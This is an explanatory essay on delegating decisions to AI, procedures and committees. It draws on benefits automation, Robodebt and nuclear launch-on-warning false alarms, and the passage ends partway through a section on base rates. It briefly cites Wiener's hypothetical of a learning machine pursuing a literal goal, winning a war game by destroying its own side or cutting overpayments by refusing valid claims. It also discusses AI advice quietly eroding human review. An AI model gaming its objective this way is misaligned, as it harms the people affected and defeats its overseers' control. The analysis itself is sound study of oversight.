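# Delegating decisions to AI compared with procedures and committees: what is new about the risk

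## What does it mean to delegate a decision, and what would make the risk new?

Delegating a decision means giving someone or something else the power to make it, or to shape it so much that the outcome is largely settled. The principal is the person or body that delegates and in whose name the decision is issued. The delegate is whatever receives the decision. Every large organisation delegates, because a minister or chief executive has time to make very few of the choices that carry their authority. The rest go to officials, committees, written procedures, computer programs and, most recently, language models. These are AI systems that learn from text to read and write ordinary language, so they can interpret loosely worded instructions and give reasons for what they recommend. People disagree about whether delegating decisions to them creates a new risk or a faster version of one that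 organisations have long lived with, partly because they mean different things by "new".

### One claim, five delegates

Suppose a warehouse worker in Britain hurts her back, drops to two shifts a week and claims a fictional benefit for people whose health "substantially limits" their work. Her doctor's letter is vague and her hours change from week to week. The principal is the Secretary of State, the minister responsible for benefits, who will never see the file.

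An official who settles the claim must decide what "substantially" means for someone on two shifts, because the rules do not define it for that case. This gives her a fair amount of discretion, which is a delegate's freedom to choose where its instructions do not settle the case. She can phone the doctor for more information, but she may also be tired, or harsher than a colleague would be.

A committee of three has the same discretion and takes longer to give the worker her answer. But its members have to use that discretion in front of one another, and one of them may know that warehouses cut everyone's shifts in January.

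A standard operating procedure is a written routine, fixed in advance, for handling a given situation. This one might require the clerk to average the claimant's hours over four weeks and pay if the average falls below sixteen. Most of the discretion now lies with whoever chose the four weeks and the sixteen hours, perhaps years before the worker hurt her back. But the clerk still sees the file and can refer an unusual case to a supervisor.

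The same routine written as software is a coded rule. It takes the worker's hours and produces an award or a refusal without an official's judgment, so nobody notices if the worker did unusual overtime during those four weeks.

A language model can read the doctor's letter, the worker's own account and the official guidance, and then write a page recommending refusal, with reasons. It can interpret the vague letter and the word "substantially", which the coded rule could not. The process involves discretion again, but software now exercises it. If an official must approve or reject the recommendation, she is the reviewer, and she reads a fluent case for one answer.

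Under section 2 of the British *Social Security Act 1998*, a benefit decision may be made by an officer acting under the Secretary of State's authority or by "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". In Australia, guidance from the benefits agency, Services Australia, lists a similar provision under which the departmental Secretary may arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The British section does not distinguish between a program that compares two numbers and one that writes a page of argument. A 2025 article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel* interprets the section as presuming human responsibility for the computer, and suggests that a fully automated process with little human oversight might fall outside it.

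### Deciding and advising

An adviser's recommendation takes effect only if somebody with authority adopts it, whereas a decider's answer takes effect unless somebody reverses it. The distinction is clear on paper, and public bodies are careful about whether their software advises or decides.

The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs most British benefits, treats its software as advisory. According to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE, the department maintains that it automates rules-based processing steps and leaves decisions to the Secretary of State. Its fraud tools also leave the final decision to staff. One of them, the Advances Model, learned from past fraudulent claims for advance payments. According to counsel, it gives each new claimant a risk score and flags those above a threshold for staff to review. But the score has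 already determined which claimants come under suspicion, and that is a kind of decision, even if claimants are never notified of it.

Other agencies divide the work between people and machines differently. Kansas has rebuilt its labor department's computer system so that machines decide some cases outright and staff concentrate on those that need judgment (PYMNTS, *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work*, 2026). Someone or something still has to decide which cases need judgment. At the US Department of Veterans Affairs, officials insist that AI will not replace the people who process claims, while a member of Congress reports complaints from staff that the processing tools produce incorrect information (Robles, *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say*, 2026). If the complaints are right, keeping human processors is a safeguard only to the extent that they can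 spot the mistakes.

So whether advice amounts to delegation depends on what the reviewer does with it. Deference means following advice without checking it against one's own judgment or evidence. Imagine a reviewer who approves 99 of every 100 recommendations. If she checked them all and agreed with 99, the language model advised her. If she skimmed them, the language model decided and she signed. The office's records look the same either way. (Economists call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the outcome real authority; here the two have come apart without anyone changing the rules.)

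Counsel warns that, under English public law, weak human oversight of an automated system may amount to an unlawful delegation of authority or an unlawful fettering of discretion, which roughly means that a public body follows a rule so rigidly that it no longer considers the individual case. Lawyers developed both ideas for human officials and paper policies. This is some evidence that the worry is old, but it doesn't establish whether the old remedies still work.

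### Wiener and the governing machine

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who named cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, posed the question in close to its present form in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). He was answering Dominique Dubarle, a French Dominican friar who had reviewed his earlier book *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948.

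Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine, that would collect information on production and markets, combine it with the average psychology of the population, and work out the most probable course of events and the best decision for the state. He treated politics as a game in the mathematical sense. The state would become the best-informed player and could, without using force, offer everyone else a choice between ruin and planned co-operation. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, points out that when Dubarle's review appeared, hardly any true computers existed anywhere, and none in France. He also shows that Dubarle's list of the new machines included devices for running postal cheques and bank services alongside chess players and anti-aircraft predictors, so the idea covered routine administration from the start.

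Dubarle himself had doubts. In human affairs the rules of the game keep changing, partly because the players react to the results, and he cited the failure of the Gallup poll in the 1948 American election. He thought predictions could stay stable only if a skilled player exploited the ignorance of the mass of people, or if the people had enough goodwill to hand their decisions to a few players with arbitrary privileges. The second condition is delegation on a very large scale. By September 1950, Triclot relates, he was assuring readers of the journal *Esprit* that the resources for scientific government had barely begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

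Wiener thought the governing machine was far too crude to seize power, mainly because it could not account for how varied human situations are. He feared that some group of people would use such machines to tighten its control over everyone else, or that political leaders would govern by techniques as narrow and indifferent as if a machine had devised them. The second danger does not require a computer. He argued that a kind of governing machine was already running on both sides of the Cold War, where a machine-like group of policymakers used a mechanical technique drawn from game theory.

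That is the background to his best-known remark on the subject, which describes bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations as "machines of flesh and blood". When an organisation uses people as cogs and levers, it matters little what the cogs are made of. He wrote that whichever sort of machine we entrust with our decisions, we will not get the right answers unless we ask the right questions. According to Steve Heims's introduction to the 1989 reprint, the book's first edition had made the complaint more politically, as a protest against organisations in which all orders come from above and none return.

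Wiener shows that a bureau and a computer can both fail by faithfully answering a badly framed question. The worker's sixteen-hour threshold can go wrong this way whether a clerk or a program applies it. That doesn't mean the two share every failure, or that whatever keeps a bureau in check will also keep a computer in check.

In the same pages, Wiener divides the machines of metal into two types. A machine that cannot learn follows its instructions literally. Wiener compares it to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's horror story, which grants a couple's wish for money through the compensation for their son's death. The remedy is to examine the machine's principles of action before relying on it. A machine that learns is more like the genie in the bottle, and nothing obliges it to decide as we would have or in a way we would accept. Wiener also distinguishes constraints, which rigidly fix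 parts of a machine's behaviour, from preferences, which only make some behaviour more likely. If the designers of a learning chess machine leave the rules of chess out of its constraints, it may turn without notice into a machine for doing something else. A coded benefit rule consists entirely of constraints, while a written instruction to a language model to apply "substantially limits" fairly looks much more like a preference.

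Wiener later softened the contrast. In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he expected learning machines to be literal-minded too. He thought a machine set to win a war game would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the definition of victory included survival. Similarly, if a benefits office trained a system to reduce overpayments, the system might do so by refusing more claims, including the warehouse worker's.

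The 1964 book also has a good account of why people want to delegate to machines. They want speed and accuracy, but they also want to shift responsibility for a dangerous decision to chance, to their superiors, or to a device that nobody fully understands but everybody presumes to be objective. A master who thinks this way is delighted with a mechanical subordinate that is efficient and obedient, "never talking back". Language models do talk back, and most of the case for calling the risk new starts from that difference.

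### A test for a difference in kind

Speed complicates any comparison between delegating decisions to AI and delegating them to procedures or committees. In his essay *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Wiener argued that the mismatch between human and machine time scales is one of the chief causes of danger from learning machines. People can in principle criticise what a machine does, but their criticism may come long after it could have helped. His example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. When an automated office goes wrong, people can therefore blame its speed, and they will often be right.

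Delegating a decision to AI creates a new kind of risk if a safeguard that limited the old risk fails even when the AI works at the same speed and volume as a procedure or committee would. If slowing down or handling fewer cases restores the safeguard, the risk is new only in degree.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reviewer in the benefits office spends fifteen minutes checking each recommendation. Managers slip ten known errors into a batch of files that officials have prepared, and she catches seven. The office then installs a coded rule and the caseload grows twentyfold, which leaves her 45 seconds a file, and she catches two. When the managers give her back the fifteen minutes, she catches seven again, so the difference is one of degree. It may be a disaster for claimants in the meantime, but the office knows it can fix the problem by hiring more reviewers or slowing the intake.

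Now a language model drafts the recommendations, with its reasons, for the same claims containing the same ten errors. She still has her fifteen minutes, but she catches only four. Her pace hasn't changed, so something about the recommendations themselves has made her a weaker safeguard. That would be a difference in kind, because hiring more people to do what she does would add cost without recovering the three errors she no longer catches.

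The test can show that a risk differs in kind, but not that it is worse. A language model that made far fewer mistakes to begin with could leave claimants better off even with a weaker reviewer, so the example keeps the number of errors fixed. Results can also be mixed, with extra time restoring only part of what was lost.

A more serious complaint is that holding volume constant is artificial, since organisations automate in order to handle volume. A British minister told Parliament in March 2025 that the benefits department's automations had handled 44.46 million claims and saved 3.4 million staff hours (Counsel quotes the figures). That is about four and a half minutes a claim, a small saving that matters only because there are so many claims. No department would give up that saving just to get a clean comparison, but it would want to know whether giving up some of it would help, and the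 test is a way to find out. Where an organisation cannot slow down, say because an enemy or a competitor will not, a difference in degree may be as hard to cope with as a difference in kind.

Whether the risk is new also depends on what the language model replaces. A clerk who doubts the sixteen-hour rule may have to argue with her manager, but the form she works from contains no new argument for refusing a particular worker. A language model can generate one for each case, which the older safeguards never had to withstand. Those who see AI as one more bureaucracy would reply that bureaucracies have always produced justifications too.

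Human advisers have always been able to argue. Wiener's 1960 essay gives the example of a clever Greek slave who must often have steered the actions of his less intelligent Roman master instead of obeying his wishes. Principals have long been learning to cope with such people, for example by asking a second adviser or finding out what the first one stands to gain. These are the safeguards to test against this older risk, and they may work where the safeguards used for a clerk do not. A language model could turn out to be new in kind compared with a form, but only in degree compared with an adviser. If so, an office would do better to treat the model's output like a clever subordinate's advice than to audit it like paperwork.

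## How do written procedures fail, and what changed when they became software?

A minister whose department employs thousands of clerks cannot watch them work. If each clerk decides for herself what "substantially limits" means, two people with the same bad back can get different answers in Leeds and Cardiff without the minister ever hearing about it. Standard operating procedures are the usual remedy. *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (Bell 2021) describes the main internal problem of a government bureaucracy as keeping junior decision-makers consistent with official policy and with one another. Written rules help with both, and they make departures easier to spot. A supervisor can easily see that a clerk has ignored a sixteen-hour limit, but not that she has misjudged how bad someone's back is. Claimants can also work out roughly what they will get before they apply.

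The drawback of a rule is that it sorts people by a feature that only roughly tracks what its drafters cared about. Bell gives the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which in 1960 barred airline pilots from flying once they turned sixty because the risk of a heart attack rises with age. The rule grounded many sixty-year-olds with healthy hearts and let younger pilots with bad hearts keep flying. Agencies can soften such rules by giving front-line staff some discretion, mainly for circumstances that the drafters did not foresee or could not quantify. So when people apply a procedure, it consists of the text plus whatever they do when the text does not fit.

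### Routines in the Cuban missile crisis

*Essence of Decision* (1971), by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, is the best-known account of what happens when leaders act through procedures. It retells the crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Most accounts had treated each government as a single person choosing the best means to its aims. Allison added other models, and the one that bears on delegation is his organisational process model.

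In this model a government is a loose alliance of large organisations. They divide up each problem, so that each sees only the part that falls within its job. Each then picks the closest match from its existing routines and carries it out largely as rehearsed, so what an organisation is doing now is the best guide to what it will do next. Leaders can start a routine, stop it, or choose another, but they rarely have time to design a new one. The details of what happens are therefore decided by people who wrote the manual years earlier with something else in mind.

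The Soviet missile sites are a good illustration. Moscow shipped the missiles in great secrecy, with soldiers hidden below decks, and Khrushchev meant to reveal them himself once they were ready. Then the construction crews built the launch sites in the layout they used at home and made little effort to camouflage them. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the work, and analysts recognised the pattern from pictures of Soviet territory. If one person had planned all this, it is hard to see why he would hide the ships and leave the sites in the open. Allison's answer is that different organisations did the two jobs. Those in charge of shipping had routines for secrecy, while the crews that built missile sites had not needed to hide them at home. Nobody in the Kremlin chose that combination. (Later Soviet accounts add that a military delegation had assured Khrushchev that palm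 trees would conceal the missiles, so ordinary bad judgment played a part too.)

Allison's main American case concerns an option that President Kennedy thought he did not have. Several of Kennedy's advisers at first wanted a "surgical" air strike on the missile sites alone. The Air Force instead adapted an existing plan for attacking Cuba, with hundreds of sorties against airfields and other military targets as well as the missiles. It also classified the missiles as mobile, and so would not promise to destroy them all, since some might be moved before the bombers arrived. By Allison's account, civilian analysts later found that moving a missile took days and that a limited strike was more promising than it had looked, but by then Kennedy had announced a naval blockade. The blockade may well have been the better choice, but an Air Force classification had shortened the list he chose from,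 and to that extent he had delegated the decision to whoever drew up the categories.

Stephen Krasner objected in *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (1972) that blaming routines lets presidents off too easily, because they appoint the heads of these organisations and can override a routine when they care enough. Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond added in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992) that simple routines can combine to produce quite sophisticated behaviour. I think both objections are fair.

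 Neither removes the problem, because a leader can override only a routine that he knows is running.

### When the rule becomes the purpose

Allison's routines went wrong when nobody was watching them. In an earlier essay, *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), the sociologist Robert Merton asked why officials cling to a rule even when they can see that it does not fit the case. He argued that an organisation needs its staff to behave reliably, so it trains them to follow the rules strictly and rewards them for doing so. In time, staff become devoted to the rules themselves rather than to their purpose. They then cannot adapt to cases the drafters never imagined, and the habits that usually make the office efficient lead it to act absurdly in those cases.

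Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that he had broken his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had gone on an American ship with an American expedition to a base called Little America.

Merton attributes this rigidity largely to officials' careers. Those who expect steady promotion and a pension have good reason to be cautious and to treat the rulebook as their protection. This explanation doesn't apply to software, which has no career and is rigid because it can only follow its code. A clerk, unlike a program, can also recognize when a rule produces a ridiculous result. The clerk who turned Balchen down could see this, as could her superiors and the newspapers, and Congress eventually made him a citizen by a special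 act.

### Where the discretion went

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), by the public administration scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis, describes how computers changed the work of officials. It starts from Michael Lipsky's term "street-level bureaucrat", meaning a police officer, teacher or welfare worker who meets the public and exercises discretion. Officials at the Dutch student grants agency once worked through paper files and used their judgment. Later, screens led them through fixed questions, which the paper calls screen-level bureaucracy. Eventually the computer decided nearly all the cases, and the remaining staff built the system, managed it or answered students' questions. The paper calls this system-level bureaucracy.

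As with the sixteen-hour limit, whoever sets the rule now has the discretion. A designer or a policy lawyer decides once, for every student, what counts as living away from home. This may well be fairer than leaving the decision to several hundred clerks, but any mistake in the rule applies to every student, and nobody at the counter can correct it.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the law professor Danielle Citron explained why the legal safeguards did not move with the discretion. Traditionally, an American agency that ruled on one person's case owed that person notice and a hearing, and an agency that made a general rule usually had to let the public comment first. Benefits software does both. Its programmers settle general policy questions without public comment, and the software then decides individual cases with little explanation that anyone could contest at a hearing.

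Her main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which went live in September 2004 and made hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions and calculations. Programmers had mistranslated hundreds of rules into code. The error rate for food stamps rose from about 2.9 per cent to 7.4 per cent in 2005, against a national rate of 5.5 per cent. After years of repairs, claimants still could not easily tell whether a wrong decision came from a badly coded rule or from a wrong fact about them.

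Translating a written rule into code can introduce errors. Federal law limits unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions, which refer to still others. A programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Automation can also influence which policies officials adopt. Citron reports that in Massachusetts, technology specialists talked officials out of benefit policies that would have been hard to automate. A later paper, *The Automated Administrative State* (2020), concludes that erroneous rules got into benefits software more often through mistake or inattention than by design.

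Citron also noticed a problem with how American courts weigh the cost of an extra safeguard against the accuracy it would add. Paying an expert once to decipher a benefits program is expensive but could correct thousands of decisions. A court weighing one claimant's hearing is likely to find it too expensive, so the flaw can survive any number of individual appeals, even if the program is slowed down.

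### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials asked for something unlawful and programmers built roughly what they asked for, so the programmers were not the main problem. Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the public inquiry, explained how the scheme worked in an overview chapter in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

For years the Department of Human Services, which paid Australian benefits, had compared the income that claimants declared each fortnight with the annual totals that employers reported to the tax office. A mismatch did not prove an overpayment, but it gave staff a reason to check. Each year compliance officers reviewed the roughly 20,000 files with the largest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read each file and contacted the claimant. If that did not explain the gap, the officer required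 the employer to provide more specific payment information.

Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. At 20,000 a year, checking them all would have taken 43 years. The new process used the employer's annual figure as the main evidence of what somebody had earned. The department wrote to the claimant, who had to go online and explain why that figure didn't match the income she had reported. If she did not reply, or simply confirmed that the annual total was right, the system spread the total evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year. If the resulting income for any fortnight was too high for the benefit she had received, the system raised a debt, and the department could add a 10 per cent penalty.

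The checks reached back about five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to use the website.

An example with one person shows the mistake. Suppose a kitchen hand earns A$26,000 over 13 fortnights and then loses her job. She claims benefit for the other 13 fortnights of the year and truthfully declares that she is earning nothing. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above A$150.

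| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on her actual income | none | A$500 |
| Benefit due on her averaged income | none claimed | A$75 |

She received exactly what the law allowed. Averaging makes it appear that she was overpaid A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, a debt of A$5,525, or A$6,077.50 with the penalty.

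Averaging understates her income while she is working and overstates it while she is not. The errors don't cancel out, because she claimed benefits only while she was out of work, so only the overstatement produces a bill. Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight would have lost nothing. The method therefore worked worst for people with irregular earnings, who are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who reported to the commission, singles out students, because the academic year and the tax year don't line up.

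Australian law based entitlement on what a person actually earned each fortnight. In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with this. The proposal sent to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the Cabinet submission, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared the other four people referred by the Royal Commission of corrupt conduct.

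In September 2016 the department moved from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 notices a week. Its own figures show that by late January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaging against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. Some first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Newspapers reported that families had received demands at Christmas and that a young man had died by suicide.

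The scheme ran for almost three more years, until November 2019. It ended after the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, concluded that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. *Accountability and justice*, which made the case for a Royal Commission, estimated that about 433,000 people had faced illegitimate debts. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants, on top of an earlier settlement of A$112 million. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, compared with the A$1.7 billion that the budget package containing Robodebt was supposed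 to save over five years.

### Speed, or the missing official?

The Royal Commission into Robodebt concluded that removing human intervention was "a key factor in the harm it did", according to ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*. The same article reports that the department was trying to carry out as many checks in a week as it had usually made in a year. The removal of human intervention and the increase in checks are different explanations for the harm, and the test of holding speed and volume constant helps to separate them.

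Some of the failures do seem to have come from haste and volume. The online platform crashed, staff struggled with it as much as claimants did, and the department had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries. Nobody had tested the screens with users before the launch, and testing was not due until 2017. A slower rollout would have exposed many of these problems while they affected only a few thousand people.

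If Robodebt had kept its rule but handled only the old 20,000 cases a year, far fewer people would have received false debts, but the kitchen hand who missed her letter would still have owed A$6,077.50. Under the old process, an officer would have responded to her silence by asking her employer when she had worked, whereas the new process went straight to averaging. Pilots in 2015 had shown that most people would not respond, with only about 40 per cent making contact. Slowing the scheme would not have restored the officer's check with the employer, so by the test, Robodebt differed in kind from the manual reviews it replaced.

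The computer was only part of the explanation. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the employer's annual figure if the claimant did not respond. The kitchen hand would have got much the same bill. The useful safeguard had been an officer with the time, authority and instructions to find out what had happened. Management could take those away without buying any software. It could also have kept them alongside software, as it had when computers only flagged mismatches for staff to investigate.

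Automation lowered the cost of pursuing debts. Checking with employers in more than 800,000 cases would have required a huge number of officers, while sending letters and dividing annual income by 26 was cheap. The shortage of staff had been a crude safeguard because it forced the department to start with the cases most likely to be real.

Michigan provides a rough comparison. Between 2013 and 2015, its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud. The system sometimes spread earnings evenly over time, much as Robodebt did, and it could treat a claimant's failure to answer a questionnaire as grounds for a fraud finding. When the agency later reviewed its findings, it reversed about 85 per cent of those the computer had made alone and about 44 per cent of those in which staff had taken some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't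 show exactly how much staff helped. The results do suggest that staff caught some errors, but also that involving them was a poor safeguard, since nearly half of the findings they took part in were still wrong.

Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) describe in *De-Risking Automated Decisions* how front-line staff routinely use common sense to check bad instructions, and how auditors can ask them why they did something. Machines follow their instructions exactly, without warning anyone that an instruction is bad. An organisation that replaces its staff with software therefore loses a source of warnings about its own rules, often one it never counted as a safeguard. Staff warnings only help if the organisation listens to them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended genuine consultation with front-line staff when new programs are designed, and a way for managers to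 review and answer their feedback.

### What a fixed text still allows

A coded rule is rigid, but it stays the same from one case to the next, and anyone who obtains it can compare it with the law. People repeatedly did this with averaging. They could do it without studying thousands of cases, by asking whether an annual total can show what somebody earned in a particular fortnight. The department's lawyers saw the problem in 2014 from a description of the proposal, before the first letter went out. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual benefit decisions, set debts aside because averaging alone could not prove them. A law firm reached the same view in a draft opinion in August 2018, and government solicitors gave similar advice in March 2019.

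Testing the system would have been just as simple. An official could have made up a case like the kitchen hand's, run it through the system and compared the answer with the one the law required. The same case would have produced the same answer the next day, and correcting the rule would have fixed every later case like it.

A court can also reject a fixed rule in a single ruling. In *Amato* in 2019, the Federal Court declared that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Because the same rule had produced all the affected debts, the government could identify them together and cancel or refund them. If several thousand officials had each misjudged their own cases, claimants might have had to challenge the decisions one at a time.

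It took five years, however, because the department kept the rule from coming before anyone who could strike it down. When the tribunal ruled against averaging, officials corrected the individual case and kept using the method, which was easier because the tribunal's first-level decisions were unpublished. When another claimant, Masterton, went to the Federal Court, the department recalculated her debt as zero, hoping to end the case. Debt notices did not explain the calculation, so few people could have known what to challenge. Holmes's commission recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and give affected people a clear way to seek review. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to audit such systems.

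Governments sometimes keep the rules secret. The Dutch authorities did not disclose the indicators in SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, before a court struck the system down in 2020, partly for its opacity. *Governing AI Decision-Making* (Mark and Morison, 2025) also describes how the French family benefits agency at first refused to release its scoring code, arguing that this would help fraudsters. Governments choose this kind of secrecy, and a court or legislature can reverse that choice.

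Even when a procedure is open to inspection, its reviewer can be misled. The Ombudsman examined Robodebt's business rules in 2017 and concluded that they accurately reflected the law. The software's output included no argument for any debt, so people had to supply one. Officials had given him a new in-house legal opinion that supported averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. When he pressed them for the 2014 advice, they supplied it with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. For the next two years, ministers and officials cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

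## What did launch on warning hand over to machines?

Launch on warning is a policy of firing nuclear missiles once sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. The National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental group in Washington that gets secret government records declassified, traces American discussion of it back to 1958. The policy exists because land-based missiles sit in fixed silos that an enemy can target, so a surprise attack may destroy any that have not been launched. Australia could refund the Robodebt money once a court had rejected averaging, but a government that fires nuclear missiles because of a false alarm cannot call them back. Its leader will have had less than half an hour to find the mistake.

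### From the sensor to the silo

By the early 1970s, an American launch on warning would have gone roughly like this. Satellites pick up the infrared glow of rocket exhaust, and computers turn the signal into a count of missiles on a screen, with no person involved. Officers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that runs the warning system, judge whether the signal is real and telephone more senior people if they take it seriously. The President then decides whether to launch. If he gives the order, staff transmit a coded message, and crews in underground capsules authenticate it and turn their keys. After that the process is automatic again, because nobody can recall a missile in flight.

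Estimates of how long the launch itself would take varied. The think tank RAND calculated in 1975 that Minutemen, the main American land-based missiles, would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the President's decision. Analysts at the aircraft manufacturer McDonnell Douglas allowed fifteen minutes, four to send and decode the order and eleven for the crews to carry it out. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a persistent critic of the policy, thought the crews needed three minutes at most. Subtracting either of the first two estimates from the warning time gives the time left for people to think.

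| First warning comes from | Minutes until impact | Left if launching takes 7 minutes | Left if launching takes 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | about 30 | 23 | 15 |
| Ground radars alone | about 15 | 8 | 0 |

Officers have to assess the signal, find the President, explain his options and get an answer within the times shown in the last two columns. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

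The President kept the formal authority to launch, but machines took over the job of establishing whether an attack was under way. A President who must act before anything explodes has no direct evidence of an attack except the machines' warning. In 1970, a Pentagon advisory panel warned that possibly no President could be sure an attack was in progress without confirmation that nuclear weapons had gone off. The President's real authority depended on how much of the alarm he and his officers could check in the time they had.

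Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, wanted to avoid the problem by making sure that enough missiles survived an attack. According to a witness, he told an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he and Kennedy were in office, even if that meant building 10,000 Minuteman missiles. In the late 1970s Harold Brown, defence secretary under Carter, supported adding launch on warning to the war plan as an option because he thought an enemy would hesitate to attack silos that might be empty by the time its warheads arrived. One critique from inside the Carter administration was that, although a President could decide in a few minutes, policy should not force him to.

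The Reagan administration compromised in its 1981 directive on nuclear planning, which ruled out relying irrevocably on launch on warning but left Soviet planners unsure whether the United States would do it. Neither George W. Bush nor Barack Obama changed the posture, although Bush had criticised keeping so many weapons on high alert when he was running for president, and Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff had defined the same way as launch on warning.

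### Advance authority and the Soviet Perimeter system

Launch on warning leaves the President in charge but gives him very little time. Under predelegation, he authorizes named commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons without him in certain circumstances, for instance if an attack has begun and they cannot reach him. Eisenhower issued instructions of this kind in the late 1950s. The delegate is a general, who can hesitate or ask questions. According to Blair's account in the National Security Archive collection, the American instructions required these commanders to wait for confirmation of an attack, but not for massive destruction.

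In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union put into service a system called Perimeter, which Western writers nicknamed the Dead Hand. By most accounts, it stayed off until the leadership switched it on during a crisis. It then monitored for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for a loss of contact with the General Staff. If it detected both, a few duty officers in a bunker gained the power to launch, and special rockets would broadcast their order to the missile fields. Accounts differ on whether the designers ever seriously planned to do without the officers.

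Perimeter gave machines a larger part than American launch on warning did, but it required evidence of explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a glow detected by satellite. It may also have relieved some of the pressure on Soviet leaders, because a leader who expects retaliation even if he dies has less reason to fire on a doubtful alarm. So the amount of automation is a poor guide to the danger of a false alarm, which depends at least as much on the evidence that triggers the process.

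### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live system. Fighters took off, and the President's emergency command aircraft took off without him aboard. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites directly, learned that none was detecting missiles, and called off the alert after about six minutes. That autumn, William Odom of the White House national security staff had argued for dropping the launch-under-attack option because the warning systems were "just not good enough".

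On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles coming from submarines, then many more, then none, then more again. Bomber crews started their engines. The duty officers telephoned NORAD, whose own screens showed no attack, while the numbers on Strategic Air Command's screens kept changing in ways that made no military sense. Three days later it happened again. Engineers traced the fault to a cheap computer chip in a communications device. The device continually sent test messages with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the faulty chip turned some of the zeros into twos.

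On 26 September 1983, sunlight reflecting off high clouds caused a new Soviet satellite system to report one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Three weeks earlier the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, describes a country on alert for retaliation. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre, reported a false alarm before he could know that it was one. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and that he did not trust the new system. Ground radars had not detected any missiles either.

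Scharre's claim that the world "almost ended" that night may be too strong, since Petrov controlled no missiles and his superiors could also have doubted the alarm. But if he had reported an attack, they would have had less time than he did to question it, and they would have had to disagree with his report.

The American officers could check the screens against the sensors because the fault lay between the two. Petrov's satellites had detected something, so he had to judge whether it looked like a war. Both checks depended on the machines' output being crude. Petrov's system reported only a count of five missiles, so he could easily see that the number was strange for an attack.

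Borning (1987) used NORAD's false alerts to ask whether a computer failure could start a nuclear war. Most of the alerts never came close to starting one. A 1980 report by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences to assess sensor readings in the eighteen months to June 1980, nearly seven a day. All of them followed either a physical event that a sensor had detected or a change in how the sensors were set up. The senators listed false information from a computer or communications equipment as another possible cause of alerts. Such false information caused the 1979 and 1980 alarms. Officers dismissed several odd readings a day, but they had much less practice with alarms of this kind.

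### How often would an alarm be real?

Suppose that the chance of a real attack in any year, which statisticians call the base rate, is 1 in 1,000, and that the sensors would never miss an attack but produce one serious false alarm a year. Over a thousand years, officers would see about a thousand false alarms and one real one. Only about 1 in 1,000 alarms would be real, even with sensors that never miss an attack, because attacks are so rare.

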